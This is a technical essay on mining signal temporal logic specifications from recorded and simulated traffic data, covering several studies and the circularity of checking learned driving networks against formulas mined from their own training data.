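A person who writes a template draws on knowledge that isn't in the traces, for example that the gap a driver needs depends on speed. Large language models have learned a lot of such knowledge from text, and they can write formulas. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to draft STL specifications of dangerous traffic situations. The model's input is a description in words, such as a vehicle cutting in at a short gap, not a set of recordings.

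An automatic checker then verifies that each clause in the draft states which vehicle it may change and which vehicles it may refer to. Clauses for the car under test may refer to the attacking vehicle only after the attack has begun. If a clause breaks either rule, the checker returns an error message and the language model tries again. Another program turns the accepted specification into vehicle trajectories, and a monitor for the same specification filters them. The system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 standard types of pre-crash situation that the public driving data could represent.

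This result shows that a language model can write usable STL for driving, but it doesn't test mining. In mining, one could have such a model propose a few dozen templates with open parameters, fit them to the recordings and compare their errors on labelled traces. The search would then cover dozens of structures instead of millions, and most would probably make sense to an engineer. But it would favour rules that people have already written down, so it might miss the surprising ones that make mining worthwhile. The checker used by Zeng and colleagues can detect malformed formulas, but it wouldn't correct this bias or catch a plausible rule that is false. Only traces can show whether drivers actually follow a rule.

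## What have miners found in recorded traffic?

NGSIM and highD contain the movements of many thousands of vehicles, but neither dataset labels any driving as acceptable or unacceptable. One team mined the I-80 recordings without labels. Karagulle and colleagues used the vehicle type, which highD gives for every track, as the label. Others turned to simulators, where they could create the situations and label the results themselves.

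### Congested traffic on Interstate 80

In 2021, three researchers used a genetic search to mine complete formulas without a template from the I-80 recordings. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this with unlabelled data from real traffic. The recordings cover 5,678 vehicles in three 15-minute periods, from the build-up of congestion to the peak of the rush hour.

They described each vehicle by nine signals: its speed and its distance to the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions. The directions are named after compass points, as if every car were heading east, so E is the distance to the vehicle ahead, W to the one behind, and N and S to those alongside. The team left out lane numbers and absolute positions because these would mean nothing on another road. They cut the tracks into overlapping 20-second windows and rescaled every signal to run from 0 to 1.

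The search could use "not", "and", comparisons of one signal with a constant, and past-time operators such as "at some point between 1.5 and 7.8 seconds ago". To keep the formulas readable, the researchers limited how deeply temporal operators could be nested. Each run kept a population of 500 formulas for 50 generations and took about 65 minutes on a computing cluster. Ten runs with different random seeds produced ten formulas, including this one:

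(S < 69.59 ft) ∧ (E > 25.12 ft) ∧ ¬(NW < 104.98 ft) ∧ (speed < 37.93 ft/s)

In metric units, the vehicle to the south is less than 21.2 m away, the one ahead more than 7.7 m, and the one diagonally behind on the north side at least 32 m, while the car is travelling below 42 km/h. The researchers conclude that their formulas closely mimic a car stuck in dense traffic, and this one is compatible with a traffic jam. But it contains no temporal operator, so it describes only the last of the 200 samples in each 20-second window. The ten formulas averaged about one temporal operator each.

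The larger problem is that the search minimised the average absolute robustness, which favours formulas that the traces only just satisfy or only just violate. Take the ten recordings from the one-class example, with closest approaches of 3, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20 m, and the template G[0,5] (d ≥ p). At 3 m, the strictest threshold that all ten satisfy, the average absolute robustness is 12.5 m. At 16.5 m it is 2.9 m, the minimum, although five of the ten drivers violate the formula. For this template, the objective selects the median closest approach rather than a limit that every driver respects. In the I-80 results, the robustness values cluster symmetrically around zero, so many of the recorded cars violate the formulas mined from them.

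The objective also gives a formula and its negation the same score, because "not" changes only the sign of the robustness, which the objective ignores. For example, "the gap ahead is more than 7.7 m" scores the same as "the gap ahead is at most 7.7 m". Even a contradiction can score well. The formula "at some moment, the speed was both below and above 10 m/s" is false for every car, but its robustness is minus the smallest difference between the speed and 10 m/s, which is almost zero for any car whose speed passed through that value. None of the five formulas the researchers printed is a contradiction, but the objective would not have prevented one.

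The ten formulas had a median tightness score of 0.063 on the rescaled signals. If the distances range from zero to 485 ft, the limit beyond which the researchers ignored other vehicles, this corresponds to about 9 m. They suggest 0.25 as an adequate tolerance, or about 37 m on the same scale, several times the length of a car. The overlap between NGSIM's cameras adds an error of up to 4 m to some gaps, more than half of the 7.7 m threshold in the formula above.

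The researchers report that they set distances beyond 485 ft to minus infinity. Taken literally, this makes a car with an empty road ahead fail the condition E > 25.12 ft, as if it were tailgating. Minus infinity can't be rescaled to a number between 0 and 1, so their software must have used some finite value, and the choice affects every formula about distances.

They also present the formulas as easy for people to read, and one of their own explanations casts doubt on this. Part of a second formula is

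¬((E < 158.36 ft) ∧ (N > 42.48 ft)).

A car satisfies the formula if the vehicle ahead is at least 158.36 ft (48 m) away or the northern neighbour is within 42.48 ft (13 m). The researchers take it to mean that a car should stay no closer than 42.48 ft to its northern neighbour and no farther than 158.36 ft from the car ahead, which is exactly the combination the formula forbids. The people who designed the search misread a formula with two predicates and a "not", so an engineer reading a longer one is likely to make mistakes too.

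The evaluation compared the mined formulas only with the random ones that started each search, using the same recordings as the search. It didn't test the formulas on another road or as monitors. The five printed formulas also have little in common. Only one includes speed, and another requires the vehicle behind to be more than 39 m away, which a driver in a queue can't control. Because ten runs on the same data produced such different formulas, no single one can be *the* specification of congested traffic.

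### Telling trucks from cars on German motorways

Karagulle and colleagues had a more modest goal, which was to find a formula that trucks in highD satisfy and cars violate, using only speed and time headway. Because the dataset lists every vehicle's type, they could measure success more clearly, by counting mistakes on vehicles they hadn't used for training.

They based their template on adaptive cruise control, a system that holds a set speed on a clear road and a set time gap behind another vehicle. In its simpler version, the template classifies a vehicle as a truck if it meets two conditions throughout the recording:

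- After 2 seconds with a headway of at least 3 seconds, the vehicle must do one of two things within the next 3 seconds: settle at a speed of at most p, or close up to a headway below 3 seconds.
- After 2 seconds with a headway below 3 seconds, it must within the next 3 seconds either settle at a headway of at least q or drop back to 3 seconds or more.

Only p and q were unknown. The researchers chose the other numbers in advance, partly because their method can't search for time bounds effectively.

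That method is mixed-integer linear programming. It rewrites every minimum and maximum in the robustness rules as linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables. A solver then looks for the thresholds that leave the widest margin between the two classes, with a penalty for each vehicle on the wrong side. Given enough time, the solver can prove how close its answer is to the best one, which gradient methods can't do. But every vehicle adds variables. The first version of the method, which used a slightly more complicated template, took almost 12 minutes with 8 vehicles. With 20 it hit the time limit of one hour per parameter, and with 40 it found no solution in time.

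The fastest version fits p and q separately. It also divides the training vehicles into batches of four, solves each batch on its own and averages the resulting thresholds. Karagulle and colleagues prove that averaging works when a formula can separate the classes perfectly. For real data, where it can't, they rely on the intuition that the average should come close to the best threshold.

| Training vehicles | Test error | Run time |
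|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 3 s |
| 200 | 12.2% | 145 s |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 676 s |
| 2,000 | 11.3% | 1,507 s |

The thresholds from 2,000 vehicles were 98.95 km/h and 2.05 seconds. Calling every vehicle a car gives an error of 20.8%, because 79.2% of the vehicles are cars. The baseline, a support vector machine, had an error of 19.4%. The mined formula roughly halves these errors. Most of the improvement came from the first eight vehicles, which is plausible because the method fits only two numbers.

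Without batches, the same template failed badly on large training sets, because an exact method stopped early can give much worse results than an approximate one that finishes. With 2,000 vehicles, the solver ran out of time and returned thresholds with an error of 79.8%, about the same as calling every vehicle a truck.

For the comparison on truncated tracks, Karagulle and colleagues ran LoTuS, decision-tree software that grew out of work by Bombara and colleagues. LoTuS was much faster. Trained on 2,000 vehicles, it took 52 seconds and had an error of 14.7%. Its lowest error was 13.7%, with 200 vehicles. Karagulle and colleagues describe this as the lowest error on truncated tracks, but their table lists 13.2% for the version without batches, trained on 40 vehicles. Both figures are slightly optimistic because each is the lowest of six results, one per training size, on the test vehicles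 themselves.

LoTuS found the structure of its formulas itself, and the formulas grew with the training set. From eight vehicles, it learned only that a truck stays below 115 km/h between 8.5 and 11.3 seconds into the recording. From 2,000 vehicles, it produced seven temporal clauses with three speed thresholds and two headway thresholds. The template gives a shorter formula because people chose its structure in advance.

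Even the short formula can misclassify vehicles in surprising ways. Suppose a car drives at 130 km/h and stays 2.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead for the whole recording. The first condition, the only one about speed, never applies because the car never has a clear road. The car satisfies the second condition because its headway is above 2.05 seconds, so the formula classifies it as a truck. The formula also classifies a truck that follows steadily at 1.5 seconds as a car. Karagulle and colleagues report only the total error, so we can't tell which kind of mistake is more common.

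The solver chose the headway threshold of 2.05 s because it separates trucks from cars. Without that context, a reader could easily mistake "settles at a headway of at least 2.05 s" for a safety requirement, especially since the number is close to the two-second rule taught to drivers. If truck drivers as a group followed dangerously closely, the same procedure with the inequality reversed would learn a dangerous headway and could classify just as well.

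### Mining simulated traffic

A simulator can supply labels that filmed traffic lacks, because its user knows what happened and why. Aasi (2024), in *Inference and synthesis of temporal logic properties for autonomous systems*, used the driving simulator CARLA to learn formulas for inferring from vehicle signals whether a pedestrian is crossing the street. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) trained monitors on simulated driving to predict violations of a safety property from sensor data.

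*Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic formulas to help predict where a car will go. The data come from over 900 episodes in the CARLA simulator, in which software drove the vehicles around a virtual town. The program receives two seconds of a car's positions and has to predict its positions over the next four seconds. The researchers used 60,701 scenes for training and 7,567 for testing.

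A clustering algorithm, rather than a person, labeled the training trajectories by sorting them into 12 groups, such as cars taking similar turns. For each group, the TLINet network described earlier then learned a formula meant to hold for the trajectories in that group and fail for all others.

The basic predictor builds one possible future for each group without using these formulas, by taking a weighted average of training trajectories. It sets the weights so that the average matches the two observed seconds and draws mainly on trajectories from that group. Of the 12 predictions, only the one closest to the true path counts towards the score.

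Li and colleagues then added information from the formulas. Each predicate is an inequality over the car's position, so it divides the map along a line. A second neural network generated 500 possible futures, and the share of them on each side of the line gave the probability that the predicate would hold at a given moment. The predictor favoured paths on the more likely side. In a further test, the predictor received the true side instead of an estimate.

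| Information about the predicates | Mean squared error (m²) | Final position error (m) | Misses by more than 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.65 | 6% |
| Estimated | 0.48 | 0.68 | 8% |
| True | 0.20 | 0.45 | 3% |

Only true predicate values improved the predictions, and estimated ones made them worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates. Their explanation is reasonable, because the network that made the estimates had an error of 0.79 m² when they used it as a predictor on its own, more than twice that of the basic method.

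But the good result with true values is little evidence of the formulas' quality. Those values show which side of several lines a car will be on at every future moment, which roughly describes its future path. They would probably help even if the lines were drawn at random, and Li and colleagues didn't run that comparison. The prediction also doesn't use the temporal operators, because the method applies each predicate separately at each moment. The researchers expect the formulas to express ideas such as "turn left", but they print no formulas and don't report how well the formulas separate the groups.

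A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, can also generate formulas directly. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Approach to Safety Specification Generation for Autonomous Driving*, trained one on driving scenarios that included both normal behaviour and cyberattacks on the vehicle. They first used safety and security requirements to define the range of possible STL formulas, and the network then predicted a formula's structure and parameters. In simulation and physical experiments, it predicted the structure correctly 89.1% of the time, and its accuracy was above 91.0% for important parameters such as safe distance and time to collision.

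Calculating such percentages requires a correct formula to compare with, which ordinary traffic recordings don't come with because many formulas fit the same trace. Liu and colleagues built both the range of formulas and the scenarios, so the correct answers probably came from the same requirements. If so, the network learned to recognise which of the researchers' rules applied to a scenario. This could be useful, for example to choose a monitor quickly during an attack, but it is a different task from discovering a rule that nobody had written down. The percentages apply to structure and parameters separately. If the two kinds of error are independent, the network gets both the structure and a given parameter right about 81% of the time.

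### Labels, tests and reviewers

The four main studies differ so much in what they measured that their scores can't be ranked.

| Study | Traffic | Source of the labels | Source of the structure | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-80 formulas | Filmed | None | Genetic search | Fit to the recordings used in the search |
| Karagulle and colleagues | Filmed | Vehicle type in highD | Researchers | Mistakes on other highD vehicles |
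| Li and colleagues | Simulated | Clustering algorithm | Neural network | Prediction error on other simulated scenes |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulation and physical experiments | Probably the researchers' requirements | Neural network | Agreement with a known formula |

The truck classifier has the most convincing evaluation, because its labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the driving and it had to classify vehicles it hadn't seen. However, Karagulle and colleagues don't report a test on a site left out of the training data. Vehicles in the same stream of traffic tend to have similar speeds and headways, so the error on unseen vehicles from the same sites may be lower than the error on a new road. A camera can also recognise a truck by its shape, without a temporal formula, so the experiment is more useful as a test of mining methods than as a source of knowledge about trucks.

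Nobody outside the research teams reviewed the I-80 or highD formulas. The I-80 researchers judged readability by reading the formulas themselves and counting the nodes in each formula's derivation tree; the median was 52.5. The tree records every step in building the formula, including each digit of its constants, so the count is hard to relate to the effort of reading the formula. Karagulle and colleagues call the LoTuS formula less interpretable than their own, which seems right, but they didn't ask any engineers to use either one.

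These studies have found formulas that describe congestion, distinguish vehicle types and retrieve manoeuvres, but none of these formulas has been shown to separate safe from unsafe driving in real traffic. None of the studies used an independent judgement of which recorded drivers were dangerous. This includes the earlier examples from real roads, such as the lane changes that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues called aggressive and the manoeuvres that Mell and colleagues retrieved.

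### When people supply the rule and data supply the numbers

Traffic law is an obvious source for such a formula and needs no mining. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff expressed traffic rules in temporal logic and trained neural networks to predict violations in a recorded highway dataset. The networks receive numerical versions of the predicates, which indicate how close a vehicle is to breaking a rule. Because the law determines which behaviour counts as a violation, a bad habit is still a violation however often it occurs in the data.

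But many laws are too vague for a program to check. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguity to Precision*, give the example of rules that tell drivers to "not impede" others. Their method takes the formula's structure from the law, and makes the formula precise by reasoning about the rule and optimising on data from safety-critical events. These events are useful because they show driving that nearly went wrong, which most ordinary recordings don't.

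Data can also come from asking people which of two drives they prefer. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues used such preferences in 2024 to personalise autonomous vehicles. Their method uses weighted STL, which multiplies the robustness of each part of a formula by an adjustable positive weight. The method keeps the formula fixed and searches for weights that rank drives in the order people prefer.

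Suppose the rule is that the gap must always be at least 12 m and the speed at most 30 m/s. On drive A, the smallest gap is 14 m and the top speed is 24 m/s, so the margins are 2 m and 6 m/s. On drive B, the smallest gap is 17 m and the top speed is 27 m/s, so the margins are 5 m and 3 m/s.

| Weight on the gap | Weight on the speed | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

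With equal weights, B scores higher. If a passenger prefers A, the learner can reverse the order by raising the weight on the gap to 3. The higher weight makes the gap less important here because the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, and multiplying the gap margin by 3 makes it less likely to be the smaller one.

A drive with a gap of 11 m always ranks below A and B, because its score is negative and multiplying by a positive weight can't change the sign. The method's safety guarantee is that passengers can influence the driving style but can't make a violation look acceptable. This guarantee depends on the rule being right. Passengers' answers don't change the 12 m or the 30 m/s, so a person still has to justify those numbers.

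Weights also can't represent every preference. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) considers a formula with two conditions joined by "and", and four traces that satisfy it with margins of (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). Of the 24 ways to rank four traces, the paper lists seven as achievable with some choice of weights. The correct number appears to be six, because two of the listed rankings are impossible and one possible ranking is missing. One of the impossible rankings places the third trace above the second, which requires a larger weight on the first condition than on the second, and the first trace above the fourth, which requires a smaller one. The other reverses both comparisons, which also places contradictory requirements on the weights.

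In all six, either the first or the last trace ranks lowest, so no weights can place both of these lopsided traces above the two balanced ones. The learner would therefore treat a passenger as inconsistent if they liked either a very large gap or a very low speed but disliked compromises between them.

One remedy is to write the formula twice and join the copies with "or". The new formula is true of exactly the same traces, but each copy has its own weights, and together they can produce all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but doesn't help. So two formulas can be equivalent as safety rules and still differ greatly in the preferences they can express.

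Karagulle and colleagues tested their theory on a robot navigation task, not on driving. They found that a practical formula may be unable to produce every ranking of similar trajectories. This could be a serious limitation for cars, since passengers comparing driving styles on the same route would be choosing between very similar trajectories.

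## Do mined specifications escape the circle of specifying a learned system by more data?

Engineers increasingly build driving functions by training a neural network on recordings instead of writing out rules. To check such a network they need a specification, and if none exists they could mine one from the recordings they already have. The network and the formula would then both summarise the same dataset, so it isn't clear that comparing them would test anything. The objection has four steps:

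1. Engineers use a network for a task because nobody can write the full requirement for it.
2. A dataset stands in for the missing requirement, and training fits the network to that dataset.
3. A formula mined from the same dataset inherits its errors and omissions.
4. Agreement between the network and the formula is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

### How well the steps hold up

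Recognising pedestrians is the standard example of a task that has no complete specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), which examines how the car safety standard ISO 26262 applies to machine learning, cites evidence that rules can only partly define such categories and that people also need examples. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task that mimics human perception. The difficulty extends beyond perception. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, quotes an engineer who found it hard to write precise specifications for every function of an automated driving system. His team worked with high-level metrics such as safety and traffic comfort.

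Some driving tasks do have full requirements. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which engineers could specify precisely and program using radar or lidar. They propose requiring developers to use ordinary programming wherever a full specification is possible. This rule limits what mining can achieve for a learned component. If a miner produced a complete requirement for a function, engineers could program the function directly, so any formula mined for a function that still needs a network is incomplete.

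Treating datasets as requirements is well documented. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data for perception as "an implicit specification", though not a mathematically precise one. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams that build software on large language models increasingly encode their requirements directly as "golden datasets", scoring rubrics and thresholds. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that a training dataset is part of the specification because it can introduce unexpected behaviours. It should therefore meet the usual standards for requirements, including correctness and completeness. But to judge whether a dataset is complete, someone needs the same knowledge of the system's needs that the dataset was supposed to replace.

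Salay and Czarnecki argue that "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." A specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases, whereas a training set is a finite list that may not be representative. Training doesn't count as verification either, because it makes a model "correct by construction" only for the examples in the training set.

A mined formula doesn't repair this defect. G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) applies to every possible trace because of its form, and mining adds no knowledge about the unrecorded cases. Two worlds could produce the same data files even if the recordings were accurate in one and the sensors missed certain events in the other. A miner with the same template and settings would return the same formula in both worlds, and training with the same settings and random seed would produce the same network. The network and the formula would therefore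 agree in both worlds or in neither, so their agreement can't show whether the recordings are accurate. People supply anything the miner adds to the data, such as the template, the predicates or a preference for short formulas.

Agreement still shows that the network has picked up the pattern the formula describes, and disagreement shows that at least one of them fits the data poorly. Engineers also have good reason to want any specification they can get. By Salay and Czarnecki's weighted count, only about half of the testing methods in ISO 26262 apply to software without a specification, but 97% apply to software with one, even if nobody can interpret the software. A mined formula would make many of these tests possible, but they would test the network against the data it was trained on.

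### A car that the tracker never reported

Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane less than 15 m ahead. In 200 of them (2%), the car enters less than 5 m ahead and the tracker drops it, so the recorded gap d is still the distance to the previous leader, 40 m away.

Engineers use 8,000 of these cut-ins to train a network that decides when to brake. A miner learns from the same 8,000 that the car brakes within a second whenever the gap is below 15 m, written as G(d < 15 → F[0,1] brake). The network learns to do this too. In the cases with a dropped car, the human driver braked hard, but the network's input looks like ordinary driving with a leader 40 m ahead. Drivers seldom brake in that situation, so the network learns not to brake there. The engineers then run the network on the other 2,000 cut-ins and check whether its braking commands satisfy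 the formula.

| | Tracker reports the car | Tracker drops the car |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cut-ins | 1,960 | 40 |
| Recorded gap | Below 15 m | 40 m |
| Network's decision | Brakes | Doesn't brake |
| Formula on the recorded gap | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Formula on the true gap | Satisfied | Violated |

The network and the formula agree on every held-out trace. With no failures in 2,000 independent tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for the recorded gap is below 0.15%. For the true gap, the failure rate is 2%, and in each failure the car is less than 5 m behind another vehicle and does not brake. Ten times as many recordings from the same tracker would lower the bound to 0.015% but would not change the 2% rate.

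A small amount of information from outside the tracker would be more useful. Someone who watched the raw video of 149 randomly chosen cut-ins would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that the tracker had dropped. They would have to find the cut-ins in the video, because the tracker's own list leaves out the ones it dropped.

The brake pedal signal provides another clue because it doesn't depend on the tracker. In 40 of the held-out traces, the human driver braked hard with nothing recorded closer than 40 m. Comparing the network's braking with the driver's would reveal these cases, although an engineer might attribute them to nervous drivers. The mined formula can't reveal them because it only requires braking when the recorded gap is small.

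### Missing situations and bad habits

The dropped cars are an error in the data that carries over into both the network and the formula. Even accurate data can leave out whole situations. Salay and Czarnecki note that safety-critical cases are often rare, so a representative training set may contain few of them. Conditions on the road may also drift from those in the training set over time.

Suppose drivers recorded in dry weather at 30 m/s always start braking at least 70 m before a stationary queue, and the mined formula requires the same. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 56 m. On a wet road, where it manages only 4 m/s², it needs about 112 m, so it can satisfy the formula and still hit the queue. A second sensor wouldn't reveal the problem, because every recorded value is correct. Someone has to know that rain matters and notice that the dataset contains none.

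Assumptions of this kind often stay hidden in the choice of training data, according to *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025). The paper proposes that engineers first express what they know about a domain as a causal model, which records what influences what, and then derive data requirements from it. For example, if the model has an arrow from rain to braking distance, they would ask for recordings from wet roads. Data specifications are often missing in the car industry, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports that vague requirements for data and annotations make safety-critical software harder to verify.

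Even accurate and complete data would only show what drivers do. Suppose that 95% of drivers stay at least 0.9 seconds behind the car ahead and half stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. A miner can find both numbers, but the recordings don't determine whether the requirement should be 0.9 seconds, 1.8 seconds or something larger. Crash statistics would help more, because they show the consequences of following closely. But ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", and someone would still have to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

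### Programs that failed together

A network and a formula are so different that one might expect them to make different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped the same of programs written by separate teams. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and a majority vote determines the output. If three versions each failed on one input in 1,000, independently of one another, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments with many versions of a program, now that language models have made them easy to write.

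In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

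Six of the versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, so the observed count was 100 standard deviations above the expected one. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students' locations didn't explain the overlap. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. An engineer who used version 3 to check version 20 could have missed up to 35% of version 20's failures, even though version 3 was right on 99.8% of inputs.

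Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Some of the common mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. For example, a program can test whether three radar points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

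The paper also criticises the shortcut of running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output is correct whenever they agree. The engineers in the cut-in example would make the same assumption if they took agreement between the network and the formula as proof that both were right. They are in a worse position than the students, who at least had a sound specification and worked separately.

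Disagreement between versions is still useful. The paper describes how the Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Such a comparison can detect a fault in one program, but not a fault that gives both the same wrong output.

The experiment covered one problem and fairly small programs of at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other software. They also say it doesn't show that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's proponents attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accuse them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about it. The circularity argument depends only on the conclusion that separate development doesn't guarantee independence. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental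 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak for engineers to treat independence as an axiom.

### "People can read a formula"

Supporters of mining can rightly reply that a formula is short enough to read, dispute and refute. Given the formula "the gap is always at least 12 m", a reader can see at once that it ignores speed, and a single counterexample refutes it. Finding the same omission in the training set may require searching through millions of frames.

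However, it depends on the reader's knowledge. A reader can object to the fixed gap only if they already know that a faster car needs more room. Salay and Czarnecki similarly argue that a person who could follow a pedestrian classifier's reasoning would spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. Readers can also make mistakes, as the I-80 researchers did with one of their own formulas.

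An expert can't find the tracker error by reading the rule, because d is the recorded gap, which can differ from the real one. "Brake within a second whenever the gap is below 15 m" is sensible, and an expert would probably approve it. Salay and Czarnecki describe a related difficulty as the grounding problem. One can define a standing pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. But a program that uses this definition has to recognise legs and torsos, and nobody has a complete definition of those either.

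### "The formula can come from other data"

Engineers can mine specifications from recordings other than those that trained the network. For example, they could mine drone footage and use the resulting specifications to check a network that learned from on-board logs. The two sources have different sensors, software and blind spots, so an error in one may not occur in the other.

In the cut-in example, though, the drone footage might well produce the same formula, because drivers brake when a car cuts in close ahead. The network would still satisfy that formula on the tracker's signals. The engineers would discover the failures only if they evaluated the formula on independent measurements of the true gap, for instance by filming the test car from above. New data can also help when the formula mined from it differs from the original. If the smallest gap at a cut-in were 5 m in the logs and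 2 m in the drone footage, an engineer would want to know why.

A second source helps less when its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose that another tracker also misses 2% of cut-ins. If its errors are independent of the first tracker's, the two trackers will both miss only about 4 cut-ins in 10,000. If both have difficulty with very close cars, they could miss the same 200. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume independence. Engineers have to know how each dataset was made and which cases are difficult for both systems, and they can't learn this from agreement between the datasets.

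Safety standards already require this kind of analysis. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains how the general standard IEC 61508 applies to a monitor for a learned component. Developers must establish sufficient independence between the two and analyse common-cause failures. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related if they develop the monitor to the safety level originally assigned to the component. A monitor built on a formula from the network's own training data would share an obvious common cause of failure with the network. One interviewee in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) objects more broadly that safety has been "moved from the model to the monitor instead, and it shouldn't be".

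A second recording of traffic also does little to correct for drivers' bad habits. If drivers generally follow too closely, they will do so in both recordings, and accurate formulas mined from the two will both specify a gap that is too small.

### "All requirements begin in observation"

An engineer who requires a two-second gap relies on knowledge of reaction times and braking that also came from limited and imperfect observations. If we rejected mined formulas because they are based on data, we would have to reject handwritten requirements too.

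This reply is correct, and it shows that a formula's origin doesn't determine whether it can become a requirement. That depends on how engineers get from what they observed to what they require. Under ISO 26262, they begin with a hazard, such as following another vehicle too closely. They assess the risk, set a safety goal to reduce it, and refine the goal into requirements for hardware and software. They record these steps in a safety case, so that anyone can trace a requirement back to its hazard. Mining a threshold from data doesn't produce this record, so someone has to supply it.

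Reaction times help explain why a driver needs a certain gap, so they indicate how the gap should change if a computer reacts faster. A formula fitted to recorded gaps doesn't explain its threshold, so the formula alone can't show how the threshold should change under new conditions.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using large AI models to draft specifications for systems such as autonomous vehicles, but not to approve them. They want engineers to check that each draft is well-formed and satisfiable, matches observed behaviour, and traces back to the system's requirements. A formula mined from recordings should match observed behaviour almost by construction, but to pass the traceability check it needs a requirement that came from outside the recordings.

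Kouteili and colleagues present mining as a way to rely less on human intuition. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents built on language models, suggests that mining their execution logs could provide specifications "without human expert authoring". But its proposal starts from logs already labelled "safe" and "unsafe", so it moves the human judgement into the labels. This may still help, because recognising a dangerous run is often easier than writing a formula that excludes it.

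### "A partial specification still catches errors"

Most requirements for perception will never be complete, but an incomplete requirement can still catch errors. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a constraint that every input and output of a function must satisfy. It has a condition on the input and a condition on the output:

for every input I, if I satisfies the precondition, then I and the output F(I) together satisfy the postcondition.

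A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several. For example, a partial specification can require that a classifier never label anything 8 feet (2.4 m) or taller a pedestrian. This leaves open how to classify shorter objects but still rules out many mistakes. It can also require that a pedestrian still be labeled a pedestrian when the image shifts by a pixel or when snow is falling. Constraints can also involve the surroundings, since a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

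Engineers can use such constraints to check training data, choose a type of model, guide its training, verify the trained model and monitor it in operation. Salay and Czarnecki would require the strongest partial specification that engineers can define, as well as separate requirements for the datasets.

This reply is the strongest because it doesn't claim that the formula is complete. In the cut-in example, an engineer could write the rule that whenever the driver brakes harder than 4 m/s², the recorded gap is at most 20 m. Red lights and animals on the road would cause some false alarms. But the rule would also flag the cut-ins where the driver braked hard and the tracker reported nothing within 40 m, and the video would show the cars the tracker missed.

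A miner could start from the same template and miss the problem. If the formula had to fit every trace, the miner would raise the threshold from 20 m to 40 m. If errors on 5% of the traces were allowed, it could keep the 20 m threshold and treat the dropped cars as noise. In both cases the miner takes the data as given, whereas an engineer who has a reason to believe the rule treats the exceptions as possible errors in the data. Salay and Czarnecki describe partial specifications as prior knowledge, but a mined formula does not count as prior knowledge until someone confirms it independently of the data.

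Engineers can use software to check datasets against rules they have written. *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data* (2026) translates a dataset and a desired property into logical formulas, then uses an automatic solver to check whether both can be true together. The study provides over 400 benchmark problems. Such a check can show that the data break a rule, but the dataset alone can't establish which rules it should satisfy.

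### Specifying the vehicle instead of the network

Seshia and colleagues avoid part of the circle by specifying the whole system. Nobody can fully specify how a network should recognise an obstacle, but it's much easier to specify what an emergency braking system should achieve. Their example in STL is

G(vehicle moving → distance to obstacle > Δ),

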